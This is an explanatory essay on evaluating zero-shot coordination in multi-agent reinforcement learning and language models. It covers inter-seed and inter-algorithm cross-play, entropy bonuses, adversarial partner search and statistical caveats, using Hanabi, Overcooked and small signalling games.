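An agent overfits when it does well in the conditions it was trained in and badly elsewhere. In coordination, a pair of agents, a set of training runs and a whole research field can also overfit.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0, and then learns the answer. There are 24 ways to match letters to numbers, and each trained pair settles on one of them. Bob scores 16 with its own partner. With a stranger whose code is equally likely to be any of the 24, a Bob that keeps to its own code is right a quarter of the time and averages −8. A Bob that passed until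 it had worked out each letter would pass in only about three rounds and score about 13. Inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, exposes this failure if the runs have learned different codes.

Training runs can all overfit to the same code. Suppose the training program tries codes in alphabetical order and keeps the first one that works, so that 1 is always A, 2 is always B, and so on. Every run then learns the same code, and cross-play between them reaches a perfect score of 16. But partners from another laboratory may use any of the 24 codes, and the average score with them is still −8.

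A research field overfits when researchers keep the methods and settings that raise scores in one game. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) observes that most work has focused on Hanabi, and on agents trained with the same algorithm as their partners. A goal of the original Hanabi challenge was to build agents that could play with a wide range of teammates. A method may do well in every inter-seed test in Hanabi because it exploits a feature that other games lack, such as the rule that hints must be true.

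### A gap of zero

The invented matrix below shows three runs of a method M and two outsiders, P and Q, in a game with a maximum score of 25.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| M2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| M3 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| P | 2 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 20 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 23 |

Method M averages 24 in both self-play and cross-play, so its SP-XP gap is zero. With the outsiders, P and Q, it averages 2. P and Q are competent players, since each scores 23 with its own copy and they score 20 together. An inter-seed test covers only the upper-left block of nine cells. Training more runs of M would enlarge that block but add no games with P or Q.

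### Partners from other algorithms

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, proposed inter-algorithm cross-play as a test, with every agent in an experiment as a possible partner. For two algorithms A and B, Ni and colleagues write it as

inter-algorithm XP(A, B) = average of [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / 2

where A₁ is the first-seat policy from a run of A, B₂ is the second-seat policy from a run of B, and the average covers independent runs of both. Lucas and Allen found that Other-Play and off-belief learning underperform on this measure. Their own method, Any-Play, adds a reward for diverse behaviour to self-play training.

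An agent's average score depends on which algorithms are in the pool. If it scores 20 with algorithm B and 5 with algorithm C, it averages 12.5. Adding two slight variants of B, with which it also scores 20, raises the average to 16.25 although the agent hasn't changed. A pool of published methods is therefore a biased sample of strangers, because popular ideas appear in it several times.

A one-sided test instead uses a fixed set of partners that nobody designed for ZSC. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, paired agents for two-player Hanabi with 40 such partners from four self-play methods. TrajeDi, MEP and their own method, ScaPT, each train an agent with a population of varied partners:

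| Method | Inter-seed cross-play | With the 40 self-play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning has by far the best inter-seed score but the worst score with outsiders, below even plain self-play. This pattern resembles the one in the invented matrix. One likely reason is that off-belief agents read a colour hint as a cue to play the card, while a self-play partner may mean something else by it, so the team soon loses its lives.

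Off-belief learning had the best two-player score with the human proxies in AH2AC2, so Hui and colleagues go too far in concluding that it lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. Its conventions suit partners who give hints for sensible reasons but fail with partners who use private codes. The 40 partners also favour the population methods, because those methods train with partners that learn through the same family of techniques, Q-learning. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that the 40 partners cannot represent all feasible strangers, and they report both scores.

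Inter-seed testing can also underestimate how well agents do with strangers. Plain self-play agents did almost twice as well with the 40 outsiders as with agents from other runs of their own method. However, some of the 40 were easy partners for nearly every method and others were hard for nearly all of them, so the average depends on which outsiders are included.

Nekoei and colleagues also found that off-belief agents played well with each other and poorly with ordinary self-play agents. When they let the agents continue learning with these new partners, adapting took millions of interactions. They doubt that any single algorithm could play Hanabi well with every expert partner from the first game, because good self-play policies and policies suited to coordination overlap so little. They therefore propose to measure how fast an agent adapts:

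adaptation regret = sum over the adaptation period of (best-response score − agent's score)

Measured by adaptation regret, simple Q-learning agents adapted to some partners as quickly as off-belief agents did. This measure is useful when agents will work together for a long time, but it allows practice with the partner, which a zero-shot coordination test rules out.

In some games, agents can coordinate well with partners trained by other algorithms. Kang and colleagues found that in Overcooked, most earlier methods scored much lower with partners from other methods than with partners from other runs of the same method. Their own state-blocking agents still scored high with other methods' agents, often higher than separate runs of those methods scored with each other. But conventions matter less in Overcooked than in Hanabi, so this result is weak evidence about partners with private codes.

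### High-entropy training

An off-belief agent needs a special training procedure, whereas Forkel and colleagues reached an even higher inter-seed score in two-player Hanabi with ordinary independent PPO. In this method, each agent learns from its own observations and treats its partner as part of the environment. The main change was a larger entropy bonus, the reward for varied actions. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

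entropy = −sum over actions a of π(a) log π(a)

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus.

The reason this helps is easiest to see in a game with one move. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
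|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs learn to choose action 1 together or action 2 together, for 2 points. Partners from separate runs match half the time and average 0, while two players who always chose action 3 would get 1. The entropy bonus leads to action 3 as follows:

1. Swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 changes neither the rewards nor the entropy. The mirror image of any policy where training can settle is therefore another such policy.
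2. With a small bonus, training can settle on "mostly action 1" or on its mirror image, "mostly action 2".
3. With a large enough bonus, only one such policy remains. Its mirror image must be the same policy, so it gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability.
4. If each player takes actions 1 and 2 with probability x each, either one earns 1 − 2x on average. Action 3 always earns 1, so it becomes the most probable.
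5. After training, the researchers make the agents *greedy*, meaning that they always take their most probable action. Every run now chooses action 3.

In this game the bonus becomes large enough at some α between 1.0 and 1.2. Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training ends at the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't need a list of symmetries. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate entry for every possible history and that training follows the exact gradient. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps of practical training, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

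A policy can respect symmetries without making good use of them. Suppose matching on either of two actions earns 3 and matching on a third earns 2. The high-entropy policy favors the first two equally. Strangers who choose between those two at random average 1.5, when they could have scored 2 by both choosing the third. For the same reason, the method would fail to choose the 0.9 lever.

A large entropy bonus can also make partners too unreliable. Forkel and colleagues used a version of the cat-dog game in which ending the game earns 1 point and removing the barrier loses 3. Agents trained with a large bonus learned to remove the barrier, for a total of 7 points. When removing it lost 8 points, the best symmetric policy would still have earned 2, but Alice learned to end the game. With a bonus large enough to prevent private codes, Bob guessed wrong too often for removing the barrier to be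 worthwhile.

### High-entropy agents in Hanabi

Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 added nine points to cross-play in two-player Hanabi. In larger games the gain was more than twenty points, with a coefficient of 0.08 for five players. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score:

| Players | PPO, low entropy bonus | PPO, higher entropy bonus | Off-belief learning |
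|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | not tested |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | not tested |

The previous best cross-play score for two players was also 24.30, from an extension of off-belief learning. In the three-player game, PPO with this network scored slightly less than off-belief learning, but PPO with the off-belief agents' network design reached 24.55.

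Plain self-play looked hopeless in earlier Hanabi comparisons partly because researchers chose its settings for self-play scores, which the entropy bonus barely affects. A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline for cross-play as carefully as the new method. Inter-seed cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi are also now so close to the achievable maximum that they can barely be used to rank methods, since even perfect play can't earn 25 points with every deck.

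The high scores don't show how well the agents would play with outsiders. Forkel and colleagues paired them only with agents from other seeds and agents trained with other entropy coefficients, not with off-belief agents, human proxies or people. The agents probably avoid arbitrary colour codes, and avoiding them helped Other-Play agents play with people in 2020. But the theorem guarantees only that separate runs reach the same policy, not that an outsider could understand it. It doesn't exclude codes that treat all colours alike, such as the fifth-card code that one Other-Play agent learned.

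This may be enough for designers who agree on an algorithm in advance. They would also have to agree on the entropy coefficient, and evidence from other games suggests that this choice matters.

### The same idea in other games

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also tested self-play with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, using five seeds for each. The higher value raised cross-play scores considerably in small versions of Hanabi with three or four colours. Cross-play scores stayed very low at both values in two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

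In Forced Coordination, many of the self-play runs settled on a single strategy, especially with the higher coefficient, and did well with each other. But agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 were completely incompatible with those trained with 0.05, even though nothing else in the code had changed. Forkel and colleagues had found the opposite in Hanabi, where agents with different coefficients played together almost perfectly if both values were high and close to each other.

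The two sets of Overcooked results don't necessarily conflict, because Forkel and colleagues tested bonuses up to 0.50, ten times higher than in the other set. Cross-play between their greedy agents could keep improving up to that value. The earlier Overcooked studies they cite used at most 0.1. In Yokai, however, they found no useful bonus, because the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play.

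A coefficient of 0.05 is therefore excellent in Hanabi, but it is too low in some Overcooked kitchens and does not solve the problem in Yokai. Off-belief learning's results also depend on the game. It did very well in Hanabi but came last in Yokai. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) explains why it is unsuited to hint-guess, a signalling game in which players coordinate through free signals, which off-belief learning is designed to suppress.

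To guard against overfitting, Forkel and colleagues trained new seeds for the final comparison after choosing 0.05 for Hanabi, so that a lucky batch of seeds couldn't decide the result. But new seeds can't show whether a method depends on Hanabi itself. To test that, researchers need a game they didn't use to develop the method, and they need to fix the settings, or the rule for choosing them, beforehand.

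### Searching for a reasonable partner

Instead of waiting for a stranger that exposes a weakness, researchers can search for one. A program that simply looks for the partner with the lowest score will find a saboteur. Lauffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring the partner to be *rational*, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one possible teammate. Their method, rational policy gradient, uses a third agent called a manipulator:

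1. The partner trains only with the manipulator and tries to score as well as possible, so it has no reason to learn sabotage.
2. The manipulator estimates how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns.
3. It adjusts that behaviour so that the partner's new habits lower the score of the agent under test.
4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the partner with the tested agent.

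They tried this on a self-play agent in Cramped Room, the kitchen where Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap between seeds. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the partner that the search found. The agent had learned a routine in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, while the partner had learned to go anticlockwise, so they blocked each other.

A search for the worst case doesn't show how often such partners occur. An agent could also learn to step aside for a cook coming from either direction, so the failure looks more like brittleness than a conflict that no policy could resolve. It still shows how much an inter-seed test can miss, because if every run learns to walk clockwise, no agent is ever paired with a partner walking counterclockwise.

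The rationality requirement also helps produce varied test partners. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to do well with their own copies and badly with each other. With mixed play, the earlier defence against sabotage, agents in Cramped Room averaged 220 with their copies and 2 with each other. The low score came from sabotage rather than incompatible ways of cooking, as the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser when they met a stranger. With the rationality requirement, both scores were 240.

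### Changing the implementation

Inter-seed testing has a stronger defence when the aim is to test an algorithm that all designers share. The question is then whether different versions of the code would lead to different conventions. Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with what they call cross-implementation cross-play. For versions k and m of an algorithm, each trained with S seeds,

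XIXP(k, m) = (1 / S²) × the sum of cross-play scores over all pairings of a run of k with a run of m

One test compares the average cross-play score over all pairs of different code versions with the average cross-play score within each version. If the score within versions is clearly higher, some of the agreement between seeds comes from the code.

The test used Other-Play in Yokai, with PPO as the underlying learning method. The versions differed in details that a published description might leave open, including the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. The eleven versions that played well enough in self-play gave these results:

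| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same version | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04 points, and the intervals allow a true gap of at most a few tenths of a point. This is good evidence that inter-seed cross-play was a fair substitute here, and using it saves researchers from building many versions.

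Wolski and colleagues caution that they tested only one game, one base learner and one ZSC method. Their versions also came from a single team, and independent teams might read the same description differently. For example, the listed variations don't include the choice of symmetries, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues found can more than double the cross-play score in Yokai.

High-entropy training may be more sensitive to details. One PPO setting, λ, controls how far training relies on the agent's own predictions of future reward. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05 in two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues obtained these scores:

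| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Two teams could follow the instruction "use PPO with a high entropy bonus", choose λ values of 0.8 and 0.9, and get nearly identical self-play scores. Yet only one team's agents would reliably agree with each other. The designers of a ZSC method therefore have to specify such settings or show that they don't matter.

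### Error margins and the number of seeds

The results of even a well-chosen inter-seed test can look more certain than they are. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, assumes that the scores are independent, but one unusual run affects the score of every pairing it takes part in.

In the simple case where each score is just the sum of a contribution from each of the two runs, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of √(n + 1), where n is the number of runs. With eight runs, the true margin of error is three times the reported one.

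Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each run in only one pair, as Forkel and colleagues had proposed. Eight runs then give four independent scores, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √4. In the simple case above, the average of these four pairs is exactly as precise as the average of all 28 possible pairs. If some runs work unusually well or badly with particular partners, the average of all 28 is more precise, but its error margin must account for the runs that pairs share.

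The correct method takes a lot of computing time when training is slow. A single two-player Hanabi run took Forkel and colleagues more than 40 hours with PPO and more than 240 with off-belief learning. They had only four runs per method and used the conventional formula for their main Hanabi results, so the reported error margins of 0.02 are probably too small, and the lead of 0.15 over off-belief learning is less certain than it looks. A second network design scored 24.46, which makes the lead more credible.

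Cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, as Wolski and colleagues observed in Yokai. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* describes an extreme case in which agents coordinated almost perfectly with partners from the same cluster of runs and scored close to zero with all others. The average cross-play score then depends on how the runs happen to divide among clusters.

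Suppose two conventions are equally likely, and a pair scores 24 if its conventions match and 0 if they don't. The true cross-play average is 12. With four runs, the possible results are:

| How the four runs divide | Probability | Cross-play average |
|---|---|---|
| All learn the same convention | 1/8 | 24 |
| Three learn one, one learns the other | 1/2 | 12 |
| Two learn each | 3/8 | 8 |

If each training run is equally likely to learn either of two conventions, all four runs in an experiment will learn the same one 1 time in 8. The experiment would then show perfect coordination and no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. With eight runs, the chance of this falls to 1 in 128. Rare conventions are easier to miss. If one run in ten learns the less common convention, it will be absent from a set of four runs 66% of the time and from a set of eight runs 43% of the time. It takes 29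 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Forkel and colleagues' results suggest such luck matters in practice. Two batches of four PPO runs in two-player Hanabi, both listed with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a λ of 0.9, averaged 15.45 and 22.78 in cross-play. Their self-play averages also differed slightly, at 24.51 and 24.18, so an unlisted difference in training may have contributed. A reader who saw only the second batch would think the low entropy bonus worked fairly well.

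## Can the same tests be used for language models?

Language models can play Hanabi or the cat-dog game from a written description of the rules, so researchers can run most of the tests above on them with few changes. But the scores mean something different. Agents trained from scratch in separate runs share only their code and the game, whereas language models from different companies have learned from overlapping text, so they may share conventions without having trained together.

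Schelling's objection to shuffling the names of actions is stronger for language models, because they learned those names from human writing, and "heads" may stand out to them for the same reasons it stands out to people. A designer who wants to know how well models will coordinate in practice should keep the names, but has to remove them to find out whether models can cope with a partner whose conventions they don't know.

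### What counts as an unseen partner

Pairing a language model with a copy of itself is close to self-play, because both have the same weights. Models from different families have still been trained on much of the same text, and possibly on other models' output. For such a pair, "unseen" can only mean that the two have not practised the game together and that their developers have not agreed on how to play it.

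Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree without exchanging messages. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models either to pick any answer, to guess another player's answer, or to try to match an unseen partner. The agreement index is the chance that two randomly drawn players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice gives about 1. For example, if a question has four options and six of ten players choose one option while the rest all choose another, the chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47 and the index is 1.87.

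Models agreed more than people did when told simply to pick. Their lead shrank when both were told to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. Agreement between players who aren't trying to agree comes from common habits, so a test of coordination needs a "just pick" condition as a baseline.

Models from the same family also agreed with each other substantially more than models in mixed groups did. This is good evidence that related models tend to make similar choices. Shared training text may be the cause, but that is still a conjecture, because models in a family also have similar designs and later training. Separating these causes would require models trained on deliberately different text.

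### Nine small games

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* provides the most direct test of zero-shot coordination, and it evaluates models in two forms. A *text agent* receives the rules, its role and the history of play, and chooses one action at a time. A *code agent* receives only the rules and writes a program for both seats before play begins. The prompt for both states that their partners will be independent and that arbitrary conventions often cause failures.

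Five models wrote the code: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each model wrote a program for each game in six independent runs.
2. The researchers played the two halves of each program together, for the self-play score.
3. They paired programs from separate runs of the same model, using each program in only one pair.
4. They paired programs from different models, with 100 episodes per pairing.

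The researchers treat the Matrix Game as a side experiment. The average scores for Permuted Levers are calculated from the five models' individual scores.

| Game | What the players have to settle | Self-play | Same model, separate runs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-dog | What the light means | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | What two signals mean, over ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
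| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | The same, with a hidden link between buttons and signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | How to signal a card, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | How to signal a card, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses a weak bridge first | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who gives way | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
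| Matrix Game | Which of several equal cells to choose | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | Which of five equal levers to pull, over ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In the cat-dog game, strangers can guarantee 5 points by removing the barrier, but programs from different models averaged slightly less than zero. Gemini's programs scored 10 when paired within a run, 10 when paired across runs, and −1.6 with other models' programs. Gemini would therefore have received a perfect score on a test that varied only the run. Claude's programs failed to coordinate even with those from other Claude runs, averaging −7.5. These same-model figures are rough because they rest on only three pairs per model.

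Language models can score higher in cross-play than in self-play, as the lever and bridge games show. A reinforcement learning agent practises with its partner until the pair plays well, but a code agent writes its program without playing at all. In Permuted Levers, Claude's programs averaged 2.3 when paired with the other half from the same run and 9.2 when paired with programs from Claude's other runs. Subtracting cross-play from self-play would therefore give a large negative gap. For language models, it makes more sense to compare cross-play scores with what strangers could achieve in the game.

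### Names and list order

The models' written reasoning shows where many of the conventions came from. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice knows which of two levers, blue or red, is correct in each round, and can send Bob a square or a circle. The three most common strategies were incompatible:

- Grok matched the options in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue.
- Gemini sorted the names alphabetically, so a circle meant blue.
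- DeepSeek used a square for "the same lever as last time" and a circle for "the other one".

Grok and Gemini each scored 100 across their own runs, but both codes depend on arbitrary details of wording. In German, dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*), so a German prompt can reverse an alphabetical code.

In the version with permuted signals, Alice presses one of two buttons, and a hidden random link, fixed for the whole game, determines which signal Bob sees. Bob can't infer a signal's meaning from the order of the names, but can learn it from the first round's result. If Bob passes in that round for 0.5 points and then reads every signal correctly, the pair earns 90.5. Gemini's programs did this with each other. The average self-play score was 23 points lower than in the ordinary version, while the average score between different models doubled to 51. The error margins are wide, and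 always revealing the lever would have earned 50, so most pairs still gained little from signalling.

Shared names can also help strangers coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player has card 1 or card 2, and the first player's action, A, B or C, can signal which. Either of two opposite codes earns 10, and both players choosing B earns a safe 8. A learning method that ignores names should take the 8. The language models averaged 9.5 across model families because nearly all matched A to 1 and C to 2. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs make the reverse code the only one that always earns 10. Some programs used that code and others matched A to 1 and C to 2, and pairs of different models averaged 6.5, below the safe 8.

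Text agents used names more sensibly in hint-guess, where one player shows a card from its own hand to point out a target card in the partner's hand. Sometimes no card in the first player's hand resembles the target, and the partner has to work by elimination. Text agents from different families gave the hint a person would give in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle. Code agents did badly because they fell back on sorting the cards. The same model can look like a good or a poor partner depending on whether it plays as a text agent or a code agent.

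### One shared text

The researchers also tried giving every agent the same short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under these principles, agents should reject any plan that relies on a signalling code with an equally good alternative, or on roles that the players could swap. The principles resemble the learning rule that designers agree on in the original ZSC problem, because they mention no particular game.

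In the cat-dog game, the text raised the average score for pairs of programs written by different models from −0.5 to 4.5. It helped code agents little in most other games. It also made text agents too cautious in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where GPT-5.2's score with a copy of itself fell from 83 to 50, the score for revealing the lever in every round. Rules against arbitrary conventions can thus stop agents from forming useful conventions during play.

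A second experiment searched for a better text automatically. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs in independent runs without seeing the text. A second step revised each program to comply with the text, and GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text. The search kept versions that improved cross-play in the cat-dog game and Brittle Bridge. It could make the programs compatible only through the text, although Grok had also written all of them. Under the winning version, agents should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. This version modestly improved play between different models, but not between separate runs of models other than Grok.

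### Newer models

For their newest models, the researchers report results only in the cat-dog game. They asked each model for Alice's move 100 times from a fixed position and recorded how often it removed the barrier:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, but the older GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier about 75% of the time, far more often than its successor. The researchers also paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as text agents. Pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points, though each pairing played only five games in each seat order. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice, it scored 5 with every partner, which is the score it would get by always removing the barrier. When the prompt included the shared principles, every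 pairing scored 5.

General ability is evidently a poor guide to behaviour in this game. One short game provides little evidence about tasks in which partners can watch each other and adapt, so it doesn't show that the newest models can't coordinate with strangers.

### Language models in Hanabi

Hanabi results are harder to interpret because models' training data may include guides to how people play it. The hanab.live community publishes its system, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the H-Group conventions. Two models trained on such guides could follow the same conventions, or each could apply a different part of the system.

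Text agents in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at rank 1 to point out a playable red card in GPT-5.2's hand, but the hint also covered a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only useful cards, which human players call the *Good Touch Principle*. It played the older of the two cards, the yellow 1, and lost the game with a score of zero. GPT-5.2 may have learned the principle from a guide or worked it out during the game, but the assumption failed because only GPT-5.2 was following it.

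Researchers have tested language models on Hanabi for several years. An early benchmark, *LLM-Coordination*, first released in 2023, added steps in which the model reasoned about its partner and checked its move for fatal mistakes. The largest study so far, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in the full game with two to five players. Each model played with copies of itself, using ten decks per team size. A team that lost all its lives kept its points.

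The researchers varied how much help the prompt gave:

- *Watson* describes the current position, including the visible cards and what hints have directly told each player.
- *Sherlock* adds a computed list of what every card could still be, general strategy advice, and instructions to work out probabilities.
- *Mycroft* omits the computed list, and the model keeps its own notes from turn to turn.

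Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18 with the Sherlock prompt. When the models had to keep their own notes, scores fell by about 3.7 points each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and by about 1.2 for o3. The prompt is effectively part of the agent. DeepSeek R1 had a two-player score of 6 in an earlier benchmark, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

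We can learn little about conventions from these scores, because weak play is enough to explain the shortfall. Level-1 off-belief agents score almost 21 in two-player Hanabi while reading hints almost literally, so a model that scores 15 could gain several points by tracking the cards better. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tries to measure the two skills separately, scoring both how well models play and how well they infer the reasons for their teammates' moves.

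Ramesh and colleagues tested one mixed pairing, placing a single Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. Because the mixed teams did no worse than the weaker model's own teams, the result shows no sign of conflicting conventions. But the models may have had few conventions that could conflict, and one pairing can't show how well models from other families would play together. The study compared the models with human scores from 80,699 logged games, but no people played with the models.

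The same study does show that habits can pass from one model to another through text. After training on games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, a small Qwen model began opening games by hinting at 1s and playing them, which it had rarely done before. This opening is sensible play, but an arbitrary code could spread in the same way.

Researchers can check whether models use published human conventions by looking for finesses, in which a player plays one card because of a hint about another. Level-5 off-belief agents almost never attempt these plays. If two unrelated models made them successfully from the first game, the models would probably have learned them from people.

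### Controls for language models

A fair test has to block several kinds of agreement that agents trained from scratch don't have, or have only through shared code:

| Control | What it guards against | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair different model families | Agreement between near-copies | The small games, and one pairing in full Hanabi |
| Shuffle names and list order separately for each player | Codes based on the alphabet or the prompt | Permuted Levers; for signals, a hidden random link |
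| Use new games | Published strategies | Brittle Bridge and Narrow Tunnel |
| Allow no free text between players | Explaining a plan in words | The small games and full Hanabi |
| Include a "just pick" condition | Counting common habits as coordination | The multiple-choice questions |

Renaming has to differ between the players. If both see the light's settings as "red" and "blue" instead of "on" and "off", they can still coordinate by sorting the new names. The small-games study made this change, and separately translated the cat-dog game into German, to see whether a model's choices would shift. The choices shifted, although the payoffs were the same. This shows sensitivity to wording, but a test of compatibility would pair a model given the English rules with one given the German rules.

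Ramesh and colleagues kept the game's name and usual colours in full Hanabi. A disguised version could rename the cards and shuffle the colour names for each player, while keeping the order of the ranks. If teams of copies of the same model scored as well as before and mixed teams scored worse, the mixed teams had probably been relying on shared names or published conventions.

Whether to allow free text depends on what the test is for. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gives two models different parts of a maze map and lets them discuss each move. It pairs models with copies of themselves and with models from other families. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) likewise tells players in the prompt that they will need to communicate. Both are useful tests of working with a new partner through conversation, but they can't measure implicit communication, because a player can state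 what it knows. A test of implicit communication must rule out free text and also hide each model's written reasoning from its partner.

Once researchers publish a new game's rules, sample games and winning strategies, later models may train on them. Ramesh and colleagues released more than 1,500 Hanabi games played by language models, and tested their own trained model on different decks to avoid giving it an advantage. With new decks, a model can't benefit from remembering particular cards, but it could still use conventions it learned from those games. A lasting benchmark would need to generate new rules for each round of testing and keep them private until the models have played.
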